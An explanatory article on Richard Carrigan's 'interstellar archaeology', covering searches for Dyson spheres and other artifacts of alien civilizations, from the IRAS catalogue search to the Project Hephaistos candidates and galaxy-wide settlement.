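# Richard Carrigan's interstellar archaeology: searching for artifacts of advanced civilizations instead of radio signals

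## What Carrigan proposed and how it differs from listening for signals

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to detect technological civilizations beyond Earth. Since the 1960s, most SETI researchers have looked for radio signals or flashes of light that a civilization might have sent. A smaller group looks for things a civilization would have built or thrown away. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) outside Chicago, surveyed this work under the name "interstellar archaeology". His survey, *Starry Messages* (Carrigan 2010), covers possible evidence ranging from industrial gases in a planet's air to the re-engineering of whole galaxies. Its central example is the Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of structures around a star that captures much or all of its light. An earlier paper, *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper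 Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan 2008), reports his search for such objects in an infrared satellite's catalogue.

Astronomers now usually call any observable sign of technology, including radio signals, a "technosignature". *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the proposals made so far, including Carrigan's.

An old puzzle lies behind both kinds of search. Over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Jones (1985), in *Where is everybody*, collected the recollections of the three colleagues who heard him. In 1975 Michael Hart turned the question into an argument. According to Jones's *Where is everybody?*, in *Physics Today*, Hart held that migrating settlers would fill the galaxy within a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Since neither settlers nor their engineering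 projects are in the solar system, he concluded that there are no extraterrestrials.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) defines it to include missing artifacts as well as missing signals. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that the paradox is strong because the record is so long. Even if civilizations are rare at any one moment, if the galaxy has produced many of them over its history, one should have interfered with Earth at some point in billions of years. The paper's two possible explanations are that civilizations have never been common or that they are deliberately hiding from us. Vidal and colleagues reject Hart's conclusion because hardly anyone has looked systematically for probes or traces of past visits.

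### The role of intent

Most of SETI depends on another civilization choosing to transmit and continuing to do so. Carrigan contrasted this with archaeology. People made arrowheads to hunt with and pyramids to honour the gods, and nobody built the *Titanic* to inform posterity, but each "only incidentally became a peephole" into a past society. Similarly, a civilization would build a Dyson sphere for the energy, and a distant astronomer could notice it whether or not its builders cared about being noticed.

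Carrigan suggested that a nearby supernova, a deteriorating atmosphere or a star swelling into a red giant might force a civilization to build on a very large scale. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Ben Zuckerman that as many as 10,000 civilizations in our galaxy may already have faced the ageing of their star. An interstellar archaeologist could therefore look first at stars near the end of their stable, hydrogen-burning life.

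Sending a message is cheap by comparison. Carrigan quotes a calculation that sending a single word 4,000 light-years between two dishes 200 metres wide would cost about one dollar in electricity. Sustaining the signal is harder. Few technological signals on Earth have continued for more than a century or so, and a transmission will probably stop when its makers die. A transmitter that serves many target stars also points at each one only part of the time.

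The two searches are less distinct than the pyramid suggests, because civilizations also send television and radar signals into space unintentionally. Carrigan calls these "cultural" signals. He therefore treated radio searching as a kind of archaeology and put it in the first row of his table of examples. Cultural signals are mostly faint. With the receivers of 2010, an ordinary strong television transmission from Earth would have been detectable out to about one light-year, which is short of the nearest star. The Arecibo planetary radar would have been detectable out to some 3,000 light-years, but only in the direction its beam pointed.

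A willing sender may also have bad intentions, which worried Carrigan before he began searching for artifacts. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) compared a received message with a sample brought back from space, which carries a remote but recognised risk of biological contamination. He developed the idea in a 2006 article in *Acta Astronautica*. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes the main point, that large amounts of information can cross space cheaply at the speed of light and a message can easily be so long that its purpose is not apparent to the recipient. The obvious objection is that a hostile program would have to run on machines whose logic its author had never seen. Leech judged the idea unsupportable in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, and by 2010 Carrigan acknowledged that many people thought it deeply flawed. Looking for a shroud of solar collectors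 avoids whatever risk a message carries, because the shroud contains nothing for anyone on Earth to decode or run.

Carrigan wrote that the searches for artifacts and for radio signals are "not competing programs" and that each can help the other. For example, radio astronomers planned to point the Allen Telescope in California at 13 of the least implausible Dyson sphere candidates from his own survey. When he compared all the signatures at the end of the paper, he found radio SETI and planetary atmospheres the most accessible, and he described most of the others as clouded and beyond present technology. Popular accounts treated the two searches as rivals. io9's *Are We Using The Right Methods To Find ET?* said that astronomers were searching for the wrong signs of life and presented Carrigan as the man with better ones. Centauri Dreams' *Toward an Interstellar Archaeology* (2010) described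 his view more accurately, calling the artifact search a parallel track for SETI.

### The Kardashev scale

Carrigan sorted his signatures by how much power their makers would use, on a scale the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In Carrigan's version, a Type I civilization uses all the starlight that falls on its planet, about $2\times10^{17}$ watts for Earth. A Type II civilization uses the output of its star, $4\times10^{26}$ watts for the Sun, and a full Dyson sphere would put its builders in this class. A Type III civilization uses the power of a galaxy, around $4\times10^{37}$ watts.

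Since these steps are enormous, Carl Sagan added a formula for the values in between:

$$K = \frac{\log_{10} W - 6}{10}$$

Here $W$ is the power in watts. Humanity used about $2\times10^{13}$ watts when Carrigan wrote. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so $K$ is 0.73. The logarithm of the Sun's output is 26.6, which gives a $K$ of 2.06. Each whole point on the scale represents a factor of ten billion in power. To use the Sun's full output, humanity would have to multiply its energy use by twenty trillion.

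The second decimal place depends on convention. Vidal and colleagues start from nearly the same figure for humanity's power use, 19.6 trillion watts in 2021, but arrive at 0.67 because they set the Sun's output at exactly 2. They also project that humanity would reach Type I around 2500 if growth continued at its rate since 1975.

### Carrigan's change to the Drake equation

How many such objects should there be? SETI researchers usually begin with the equation that the radio astronomer Frank Drake drew up to structure a meeting in 1961. It estimates $N$, the number of civilizations in the galaxy that are detectable at a given time:

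$$N = R\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L_c$$

$R$ is the number of suitable stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of those stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the average number of hospitable planets per planetary system. The next three factors are the fraction of hospitable planets on which life appears, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and the fraction of those that produce a civilization able to make itself known across interstellar distances. $L_c$ is the number of years for which that civilization remains detectable. Carrigan regarded the equation more as a guide to the questions than as a means of calculation. He noted that some of its factors may depend on one another and that the word "civilization" may understate what robots and computers could do.

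His own change concerns the last factor. A ruin can outlive its builders, so for an artifact of kind $x$ the relevant time is $L_x$, the lifetime of the artifact. He wrote the result as $N_x = f L_x / L_c$, where $f$ stands for the product of all the factors before $L_c$. As printed, this cannot be right. The product $f$ is a rate, so many civilizations per year, and multiplying it by a ratio of two lifetimes leaves a rate, when $N_x$ ought to be a plain number. The consistent form is

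$$N_x = N\,\frac{L_x}{L_c}$$

which is the same as $f L_x$.

Suppose that one new civilization appears in the galaxy every century and that each stays detectable by radio for 5,000 years. Then 50 are detectable at any time. If each also leaves a ruin that lasts a million years, the galaxy contains 10,000 ruins, or 200 for every civilization detectable by radio. This is the best argument for interstellar archaeology, but it assumes that every civilization builds something that leaves such a ruin. If only one in 200 does, the number of ruins falls to 50. Carrigan recognized this problem and suggested that the equation for such estimates might need another factor for the difficulty of the project, but he did not supply one.

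$L_c$ also matters to the Fermi paradox. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) treats lifetimes between about 5,000 and 100,000 years as fully consistent with our not having detected other civilizations, because several could overlap in time and still not last long enough to detect or reach one another. This limit matters less for ruins, because their makers need not be alive when someone finds them.

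Carrigan's own lifetime estimates do not support the claim that Dyson spheres, his main example, should outnumber radio transmitters. In the text he says that a Dyson sphere could last substantially longer than the civilization that made it, but in his table he assigns 5,000 years to both radio signals and Dyson spheres, so the formula predicts equal numbers of each. He had a reason for caution, because a swarm may need active steering and might collapse once nobody is left to steer it. He also called all these lifetimes extremely rough.

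| Signature | Kardashev type | Reach (light-years) | Lifetime (years) | Problem Carrigan names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 0 | 250, soon 30,000 | 5,000 | often needs intent |
| Planetary atmospheres | 0 | about 100 | about 100 | ambiguity |
| Salting a star with isotopes | 0 | about 30,000 | about 1 million | natural signals |
| Nuclear waste in a star | 0 | about 30,000 | about 10,000 | ambiguity |
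| Modulating a star's light | I–II | 60,000 | 5,000 | natural signals |
| Dyson sphere | II | up to 1,000 | 5,000 | natural mimics |
| Stellar engineering | II | 20,000 | 1 billion | blue stragglers |
| Spreading patch of enclosed stars | II.5–III | about 100 million | 10 million | confusing signature |
| Galaxy full of Dyson spheres | III | about 100 million | 100 million | dark galaxies |

Vidal and colleagues have since taken up the central idea. They define $L$ in their own Drake-like equation as the average lifetime of any technosignature, and they point out that the original equation ignored artifacts. To compare signatures, they refer to nine separate "axes of merit" from a 2018 NASA workshop rather than a single scale of difficulty. They add that the research that gets funded gets prioritised.

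### Gases, isotopes and altered stars

Carrigan ranked searching planetary atmospheres second only to radio in feasibility. When a planet passes in front of its star, some of the starlight filters through the planet's atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. By 2010 astronomers had used this method to find sodium on one planet. They had also found carbon dioxide on another, 63 light-years away, in near-infrared light from its day side. Carbon dioxide is a poor sign of industry because a distant observer could attribute a rise like Earth's, from 284 parts per million in 1832 to 384 in 2007, to natural causes. A refrigerant such as Freon would be much stronger evidence, but a low-resolution spectrum might not identify it. Carrigan also thought that a civilization would have to alter its atmosphere about a thousand times as much as humanity has before anyone could detect the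 change from another star.

This part of his ranking has held up well. Vidal and colleagues call atmospheric gases the most accessible of the planetary technosignatures, ahead of city lights and belts of satellites. The list of target gases is now much more specific, with sulfur hexafluoride, carbon tetrafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride as the leading candidates. Nitrogen trifluoride has no known natural source, and the natural background of carbon tetrafluoride is too small to see from another star. Carrigan's lifetime of about a century for atmospheric pollution now looks much too short for some of these gases, because carbon tetrafluoride survives for some 50,000 years, long enough to outlast the factories that released it. If one new civilization appears per century and every civilization makes the gas in detectable amounts, that change alone raises the expected number of polluted atmospheres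 in the galaxy from one to 500.

Industrial pollutants on other planets remain difficult to detect. The simulated spectra that Vidal and colleagues reproduce assume one part per million of sulfur hexafluoride, roughly 80,000 times its present level on Earth. They also cite a more hopeful calculation that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect an industrial pollutant on a planet like ours, but they want a space telescope more than 15 metres across for a thorough search.

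Stars offer more light to analyze. Drake and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii independently suggested that a civilization could advertise itself by adding a short-lived element to its star. Technetium would suit the purpose because it has no stable isotope, so an ordinary star should contain none and its absorption lines would stand out. Drake calculated that this would take 4,000 tons, while Guillermo Lemarchand calculated 100,000 for roughly the same conditions. Carrigan suspected that even the larger figure was too low, because it depends on every atom absorbing light as efficiently as possible. By comparison, all the world's reactors had produced about 100 tons of technetium in six or seven decades. Some red giants also make technetium naturally, so finding it in one of them would not prove that a civilization had put it there. The method also hardly counts as archaeology by Carrigan's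 own test, since a civilization would be adding the element in order to be seen.

Waste disposal passes that test. Daniel Whitmire and David Wright proposed in 1980 that a civilization might dump spent nuclear fuel into its star, where fission products such as neodymium and praseodymium would appear in unnatural proportions. Only stars somewhat hotter than the Sun would show this, since in others the material would mix too deep to be seen or the star would not live long enough. Carrigan objected that producing a visible effect could require shipping a substantial fraction of a planet's fissile material to the star. The evidence would also be a matter of degree, with spectral lines that are too strong rather than lines that should be absent. Vidal and colleagues now mention a candidate, Przybylski's star, whose strange spectrum might be consistent with this kind of pollution. The claim is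 weak because starlight alone can sort heavy isotopes in the atmospheres of chemically peculiar stars, as Carrigan had already described. Until astronomers can model such natural effects well, they can infer little about the cause of an odd abundance.

Carrigan was also doubtful about attempts to make a star's light flicker in a pattern. Red giants already vary in so many ways that he compared searching for such a pattern to a child's game of finding faces in clouds.

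The last of these proposals is to repair the star itself. A star like the Sun leaves its stable phase when its core runs out of hydrogen, although plenty remains in the outer layers. Martyn Beech, an astronomer who has written a book on the subject, considered stirring that hydrogen into the core or removing mass so that the star burns more slowly. Carrigan uses Beech's formula, in which brightness rises with the fifth power of mass, and inferred that the Sun would have to shed about 60% of its material to keep its brightness constant. However, he used a version of the formula that holds only for small changes. With the star's composition held fixed, the full fifth-power law gives about 20% for a threefold brightening. Removing either amount is far beyond any known technique, and Carrigan found no method that was even mildly plausible.

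One can look for re-engineered stars without knowing how the engineering would be done. Beech pointed to blue stragglers, stars that are hotter and brighter than their age should allow, as if someone had refuelled them. Observations with the Hubble telescope then supported a natural explanation, that two stars in a crowded cluster can merge and the merger brings in fresh hydrogen. Beech replied that isolated blue stragglers might still deserve a look. Carrigan thought it more sensible to regard blue stragglers as a natural phenomenon that resembles a re-engineered star. Theorists have since worked out in more detail what a rejuvenated star would look like. Vidal and colleagues list these models in their review but report no star that requires engineering to explain it.

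## Finding a Dyson sphere by its waste heat

A Dyson sphere is a better target than a re-engineered star, because elementary physics determines most of what a distant astronomer would see. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that an advanced civilization would probably convert starlight into far-infrared radiation on a large scale, and that astronomers should look for this radiation alongside the radio searches that had just begun. He pictured the sphere as a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits, made from dismantled planets.

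Whatever a civilization does with captured starlight, nearly all of the energy ends up as heat. The structure that captures it warms until it radiates as much power as it absorbs, and astronomers call this radiation waste heat. A civilization might store some of the energy or beam it elsewhere, but it could hardly do so with most of a star's output for long.

The temperature follows from one equation. Each square metre of a perfectly absorbing surface at temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$ watts, where $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, $5.67\times10^{-8}$ in metric units. A complete shell of radius $R$ has an outer area of $4\pi R^2$. The inner face radiates too, but that light only lands on another part of the shell, so the energy escapes through the outer face alone. Setting the escaping power equal to the star's luminosity $L$ gives

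$$T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi\sigma R^2}\right)^{1/4}$$

A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have a temperature of 394 kelvin, or about 121 °C. Its radiation would peak at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the infrared, whereas sunlight peaks at 0.5. A shell's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the star, so the range Carrigan searched, 100 to 600 kelvin, corresponds to shells from 15.5 down to 0.43 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

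Carrigan estimated that a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be near 300 kelvin. That is closer to the temperature of a lone object radiating in every direction, about 280 kelvin, than to that of a complete shell. A complete shell would need to be at 1.7 times the Earth's distance to be as cool as 300 kelvin. The difference hardly affects his search, since both temperatures lie well inside his search range.

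### Building a swarm and keeping it

Dyson's example was to take Jupiter apart and rearrange its matter, which he estimated would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Carrigan called this a bootstrap problem, because a civilization must start with a tiny fraction of the Sun's output and has all of it only when the sphere is complete. Carrigan expected construction to take much longer than a thousand years. Dyson relied on compound growth. If humanity's power use grew 1% a year, it would take about 3,100 years to increase twenty-trillionfold and match the Sun's output, which agrees with the 3,000 to 4,000 years Dyson allowed.

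A lighter design would also take much less energy to build. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, comes to about seven tonnes per square metre. Carrigan pointed out that the sphere could instead be made of thin silicon chips or solar panels. At one kilogram per square metre, it would weigh a little less than Mercury. In under an hour and a half, the Sun emits enough energy to pull Mercury apart. But a civilization would need that energy before it had a sphere to collect it, and humanity, at the rate it used power when Carrigan wrote, would take nearly three billion years to supply it.

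Some critics attacked the idea of a rigid hollow shell, which Dyson had not proposed. A uniform shell exerts no net pull on a star inside it, so nothing would bring the shell back to centre after a small push. Michael Papagiannis also calculated in 1985 that nobody could build a rigid shell strong enough to withstand the star's gravity. He argued that separate structures would block only about 1% of the starlight. Carrigan found the calculation about the rigid shell convincing but not the 1% estimate, which seemed to him to ignore very thin collectors.

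A swarm on independent orbits avoids that problem but may need active steering, which made Carrigan cautious about how long it would last. He suggested steering with solar sails, and thought that an unsteered swarm might collapse into a disk under its own gravity. Lacki's *Ground to Dust* (2025) describes how elements also begin to collide at high speed once the steering stops. Each collision can produce hundreds of fragments, and even small fragments move fast enough to destroy other elements, until the whole structure is dust. Engineers worry about the same process among satellites in low Earth orbit, which are far more thinly spread.

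A rough calculation shows how quickly this would begin. Let $F$ be the covering fraction, the total area of the elements divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. In a swarm whose depth is similar to its radius $R$, a straight path of length $R$ meets about $F$ elements. An element on a random orbit travels $2\pi R$ in each circuit, so it should have roughly $6F$ collisions per orbit. If an orbit takes a year, an element lasts about a year and a half in a swarm that covers a tenth of the sphere, and about two months in a complete sphere. An orderly swarm could survive longer, because its orbits would first have to drift until they crossed. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a filled swarm with random orbits "would immediately self-destruct".

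This is a serious problem for the comparison with pyramids. An abandoned Dyson sphere leaves dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared much as natural dust does. A sphere could therefore long outlast its makers, as Carrigan suggested, only if machinery kept maintaining it without them. Finding a dense, intact swarm would suggest that its upkeep had continued until shortly before the light we see left it.

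### Carrigan's search of the IRAS catalogue

Carl Sagan and Russell Walker calculated in 1966 that the instruments of the day could detect Dyson spheres out to 1,000 parsecs (about 3,260 light-years). According to Centauri Dreams, they also warned that natural objects could look the same. The first good opportunity to search came in 1983 with IRAS, an infrared satellite that scanned 96% of the sky. Vyacheslav Slysh searched its early data in 1985, and a group that included Kardashev searched its brightest sources in 2000. Both searches estimated each source's temperature from its brightness through four broad filters.

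Four filters give a poor picture of a spectrum. Carrigan also used the satellite's spectrometer, which showed whether a source had the smooth spectrum of a blackbody, an object that glows only because it is warm. For five of the sources from the 2000 search, the spectra gave temperatures that differed from the filter estimates by 110 kelvin on average. Carrigan then removed unsuitable sources in stages:

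| Requirement | Sources left |
|---|---:|
| In the IRAS catalogue | 245,889 |
| Has a spectrum in an atlas from the University of Calgary | 11,224 |
| Good measurements at 12 and 25 micrometres | 10,982 |
| Estimated temperature of 100 to 600 kelvin | 6,521 |
| Belongs to a spectral class that might include Dyson spheres | 2,240 |
| Suitable matches, or none, in other catalogues | 1,527 |
| Looks plausible on inspection of the spectrum | 295 |
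| No spectral line, firm identification or similar problem | 65 |
| Acceptable scatter around a blackbody curve | 22 |
| No confusion with a very bright star or an asteroid | 16 |
| Low scatter | 3 |

Two of these steps limit what the search can rule out. At the start, Carrigan excluded more than 95% of the IRAS sources because the atlas had no spectrum for them, so the search covered the whole sky but mostly its brighter infrared sources. Near the end, he removed 43 sources because their data were too noisy, though he noted that these could still be Dyson spheres.

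Most of the rejected sources were mimics, natural objects whose light resembles that of an artifact. Carbon stars are the most troublesome. Late in its life, such a star sheds its outer layers, and the dust can hide the star and re-emit its light as infrared, as a Dyson sphere would. Many carbon stars can be identified by a silicon carbide line at 11.3 micrometres, but some show no such line. Other dusty old stars emit natural radio masers, which are narrow, intense signals from molecules in the outflowing gas. Very young stars also have dust around them.

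The best match in the sample was IRAS 20369+5131. It has a smooth spectrum at 376 kelvin and no visible star, and a search for one kind of maser found nothing. The SIMBAD database lists it as a carbon star, but Carrigan could not find the evidence for that classification. Knowing its distance would help to identify it, but the distance is hard to determine because the infrared source is featureless. If it is as luminous as the Sun, it is about 42 parsecs away. If it lies at a typical height above the plane of the galaxy, it is about 2,000 parsecs away and as luminous as 2,160 Suns, which would suit a red giant wrapped in dust.

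Carrigan calculated that the spectrometer could have found a complete sphere with the Sun's luminosity out to 300 parsecs, a region with about a million Sun-like stars. If the search would have caught every such sphere, and all 16 candidates are natural, fewer than about three in a million Sun-like stars have one, at 95% confidence. That would still allow some 30,000 in a galaxy with ten billion Sun-like stars. The true limit is weaker because the 300 parsecs apply to the faintest usable spectra. Most of the last 65 sources were as bright as such a sphere would be at only about 150 parsecs, a distance that encloses an eighth of the volume.

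Radio observations could add little. A long-running survey at the Arecibo telescope had covered the positions of two of the 16 candidates without finding a signal, and the Allen Telescope observations had not yet been made when Carrigan published. He also remarked that there is no particular reason to expect a Dyson sphere to transmit. In remarks published by OpenMind, Dyson said the infrared searches failed because natural infrared sources are so abundant.

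### Project Hephaistos

The search for a partial sphere is different because its star remains visible. Astronomers can look for an infrared excess, meaning more infrared light from the star's position than the star alone should give. They can also measure the distance to a visible star, which removes the ambiguity that troubled Carrigan. However, this search misses complete spheres, which hide their stars.

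Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, is the largest effort of this kind. It combines positions and distances from the Gaia satellite with near-infrared data from the 2MASS survey and mid-infrared data from the WISE satellite. Its first paper, in 2022, set only weak limits on how common most partial spheres could be, because dusty young stars produce a similar infrared excess. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars within 300 parsecs and removed those that showed signs of youth or other natural explanations. Seven remained, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Each star's infrared excess fitted a partial sphere at 100 to 275 kelvin that intercepts between 7% and 17% of the starlight.

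Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked whether the stars were unusual. They added three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared detections had been too weak for the 2024 list. All ten had the masses, sizes and surface gravities of ordinary mature red dwarfs. The team also took optical spectra of five of them to look for a particular wavelength of hydrogen light, which young stars emit strongly while they are still drawing in gas. Four showed no such emission, and candidate I showed only a little, which ordinary stellar activity can explain. This lack of strong emission is evidence against discs of dust left over from the stars' birth. It is also hard to reconcile with debris from a recent collision between planets, since the few red dwarfs known to have that much warm debris do show the hydrogen emission.

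The stars looked normal because the infrared light probably came from other objects. WISE blurs together objects within about 6 arcseconds of each other at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and within 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A distant galaxy full of hot dust can be almost invisible in ordinary light but bright at these wavelengths. If one lies behind a red dwarf, WISE records the two as a single object with an infrared excess.

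Tongtian Ren and two colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, when they found radio sources close to A, B and G. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G is an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked where the infrared light from the other nine is centred. It should be centred on the star at every wavelength if the star emits the excess, but shift towards a background galaxy at longer wavelengths if the galaxy does.

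For B, the centre of the 12-micrometre emission is 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, it is 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint object that is probably a galaxy. The evidence of contamination was weaker for the others, and D and I showed no clear sign of it.

The Webb telescope has since observed D and E in far greater detail. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. The light of both galaxies has travelled for more than four billion years. At 15 micrometres, the star contributes only about 2% of the combined light in D and 10% in E. The images alone rule out a Dyson sphere as the source, because Webb would have seen a Dyson sphere and its star as a single object. By the same physics as before, a structure at 180 kelvin around such a faint star must lie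 within about one Earth-Sun distance, so at more than 200 parsecs it would appear at most 0.01 arcseconds wide.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra of galaxies | Explained |
| G | Sharp radio images of an active galaxy | Explained |
| B, C | Infrared light centred on another object | Very probably explained |
| A | Radio source 1.3 arcseconds from the star | Probably explained |
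| F | Small shift at one wavelength | Open |
| H, J | Faint objects nearby, but poor alignment | Open |
| I | None | Open |

Of the original seven, only F lacks a known object that probably explains its infrared signal. The other three open cases had weak infrared detections from the start. Candidate I, which may look like the best one left, passed the same archival tests that D had passed before Webb found the galaxy beside it. Korn and colleagues now treat background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten. Most of the stars have no radio source nearby, but this is consistent with the explanation because Ren and colleagues found radio emission from only 12 of 144 known galaxies of the suspected kind.

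### How the odds of a chance alignment went wrong

The 2024 team had considered background galaxies and concluded that these could explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, re-examined that conclusion to find the mistake.

The original estimate started from a density of 15,000 suitably bright and red galaxies per steradian, a unit of sky area of which the whole sky contains about 12.6. A circle with a radius of 3.25 arcseconds covers $7.8\times10^{-10}$ steradians. Multiplying the two gives the chance that such a galaxy lies within that distance of a given star:

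$$15{,}000 \times 7.8\times10^{-10} \approx 1.2\times10^{-5}$$

The 2024 team applied this probability to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives about 2 chance alignments, too few to explain seven candidates. The same probability gives about 60 chance alignments among all five million stars.

The right sample for estimating the number of chance alignments is all five million stars, because alignments helped to select the 200,000. Most red dwarfs are too faint for WISE to detect at 22 micrometres, but if a bright galaxy lies behind one, the catalogue records a detection at the star's position and the star joins the smaller sample. Any of the five million stars could have entered this way, so counting only the 200,000 leaves out most of the opportunities for an alignment.

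Zackrisson and colleagues do not accept 60 either, because the 15,000 galaxies per steradian include many that would also show up in visible or near-infrared light. Other steps of the search would have rejected stars aligned with those galaxies. A realistic estimate should count only galaxies that are bright in the mid-infrared and nearly invisible otherwise. Seven alignments within 3.25 arcseconds would require about one such galaxy in every two square degrees of sky, but surveys of the best-known type, hot dust-obscured galaxies, have found only about one in every 31 square degrees.

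That is a shortfall of a factor of about 17, but the surveys counted brighter galaxies than the ones needed here. Most of the candidates are about one magnitude, or 2.5 times, fainter at 12 micrometres than the main survey's limit. Zackrisson and colleagues consider it reasonable that including galaxies one magnitude fainter could raise the count tenfold, which would remove most of the gap. If the galaxies must lie within 1 arcsecond, as they do for D and E, the required density is about ten times higher and the gap is harder to close. But the galaxy behind E looks more like one with intense star formation than a hot dust-obscured one, so more than one kind of galaxy may be responsible.

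In future searches, astronomers could check candidates for a shift in the infrared centre before announcing them. This check would have flagged B and C, but not D, and E only marginally. Space telescopes proposed for the 2030s could survey wide areas at higher resolution. Until then, astronomers will have to examine the most promising candidates one at a time with an instrument like Webb.

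## Looking for civilizations that have spread through a galaxy

Searches for single Dyson spheres reach only the nearer stars of our own galaxy. A civilization that had enclosed the stars of a whole galaxy would be visible from much farther away. Carrigan observed that this might not be much harder than building one Dyson sphere, because enclosing each star is a similar task. In his view, the main additional requirement is better space travel.

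Simple arithmetic supports him. If each finished sphere leads to one more, about 33 doublings turn a single sphere into ten billion. Even at 4,000 years per doubling, the upper end of Dyson's estimate for growing to the Sun's full power, this takes little more than 130,000 years. Travel would take far longer. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, add that interstellar travel seems easier than building a sphere. Humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about $10^{17}$, while its deepest probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. This comparison favors space travel, because sending a dead probe past a star is much easier than settling there.

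### How long settlement would take

Carrigan estimated how long it would take to cross a galaxy, starting from the 42 kilometres per second that a spacecraft near Earth needs to escape the Sun. With a hundred times the energy, the spacecraft would travel ten times as fast, or roughly a thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed it would cross a galaxy 60,000 light-years wide in 60 million years, less than a third of the about 200 million years the Sun takes to circle the centre of the galaxy. Vidal and colleagues put the width of the Milky Way at 100,000 light-years, which raises the time to 100 million years.

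Settlers would also stop on the way, and they might not travel in straight lines. William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled settlement as a kind of diffusion. In pure diffusion, each voyage goes in a random direction, so most of the travel cancels out. If neighbouring stars are 5 light-years apart, a traveller who heads straight across Carrigan's galaxy makes 12,000 voyages. One who picks each direction at random needs about the square of that number, 144 million voyages, which would take 720 billion years at a thousandth of light speed. A growing population would cross the galaxy much faster than a single random traveller, because some of its members always happen to go outward.

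Carrigan pointed out that settlers could instead go directly to the next empty star, in which case the front would advance at nearly the speed of the ships. He adopted Newman and Sagan's view that settling a star need not take long compared with reaching it. If it does, the front slows a great deal. Crossing the galaxy takes 120 million years if settlers wait 5,000 years at each star, as long as the voyage itself, and about 1.3 billion years if they wait 100,000.

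Vidal and colleagues cite Newman and Sagan for an estimate that a civilization would take between 50 million and one billion years to spread through a galaxy. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, argue that the maximum is less than a billion years. Stars drift relative to one another, so the stars they live on would eventually carry even very slow settlers throughout the galaxy. Large galaxies are around ten billion years old, which leaves plenty of time on any of these estimates.

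Hart's argument then becomes a reason to look at other galaxies. If a spacefaring civilization soon fills its galaxy, ours presumably has none, but others may be full. One objection is that civilizations may destroy themselves or lose interest in expanding. Wright and colleagues call this the "monocultural fallacy", because the explanation must hold for every civilization in a galaxy, when a single exception would be enough to fill it. Their reply is weaker if only a handful of civilizations ever arise in a galaxy, since all of them could easily die out or stop expanding.

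### Fermi bubbles

A Type III civilization that had finished spreading through the Milky Way would be hard to overlook, as Dyson remarked. Carrigan wondered about one that was still spreading. As settlers enclosed one star after another, a growing patch of the galaxy would go dark in visible light and brighten in the infrared, but the enclosed stars would still exert gravity. He called such a patch a Fermi bubble, after a suggestion about patient space travellers that is attributed to Fermi. (The gamma-ray "Fermi bubbles" above and below the centre of the Milky Way are unrelated.)

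Carrigan made a rough check of the Whirlpool galaxy, a spiral about 30 million light-years away that we see face-on. He found no unexplained voids covering 5% or more of its area, which is equivalent to a circle about 20,000 light-years across. A bubble whose edge advanced at a thousandth of light speed would need ten million years to grow that large, so the check could miss any settlement that began more recently.

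Smaller voids are hard to recognize in a spiral galaxy because gaps between the arms are part of its normal structure. The arms in the outer Whirlpool galaxy are about 10,000 light-years wide. Carrigan doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for an artificial void even if it glowed in the infrared. James Annis, a colleague at Fermilab, suggested looking at elliptical galaxies instead, since they have little structure that could hide a void.

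A bubble would also be short-lived. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, simulated probes spreading at a thousandth of light speed from a star about as far from its galaxy's centre as the Sun is. Half of the stars were enclosed after 25 million years, when the simulation stopped the expansion. Within another 250 million years, the galaxy's rotation had stretched the dark patch into a spiral that looked much like ordinary dust lanes. The spiral would eventually blend into a uniformly dim disk, although a darkened central bulge could stay dark for billions of years.

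If every large galaxy were settled once, at a random time in ten billion years, and settling it took 60 million years, only about one galaxy in 170 would be partway through the process now. Fully settled galaxies should therefore be much more common than galaxies with bubbles, if any galaxies have been settled at all.

### Galaxies that are too dim

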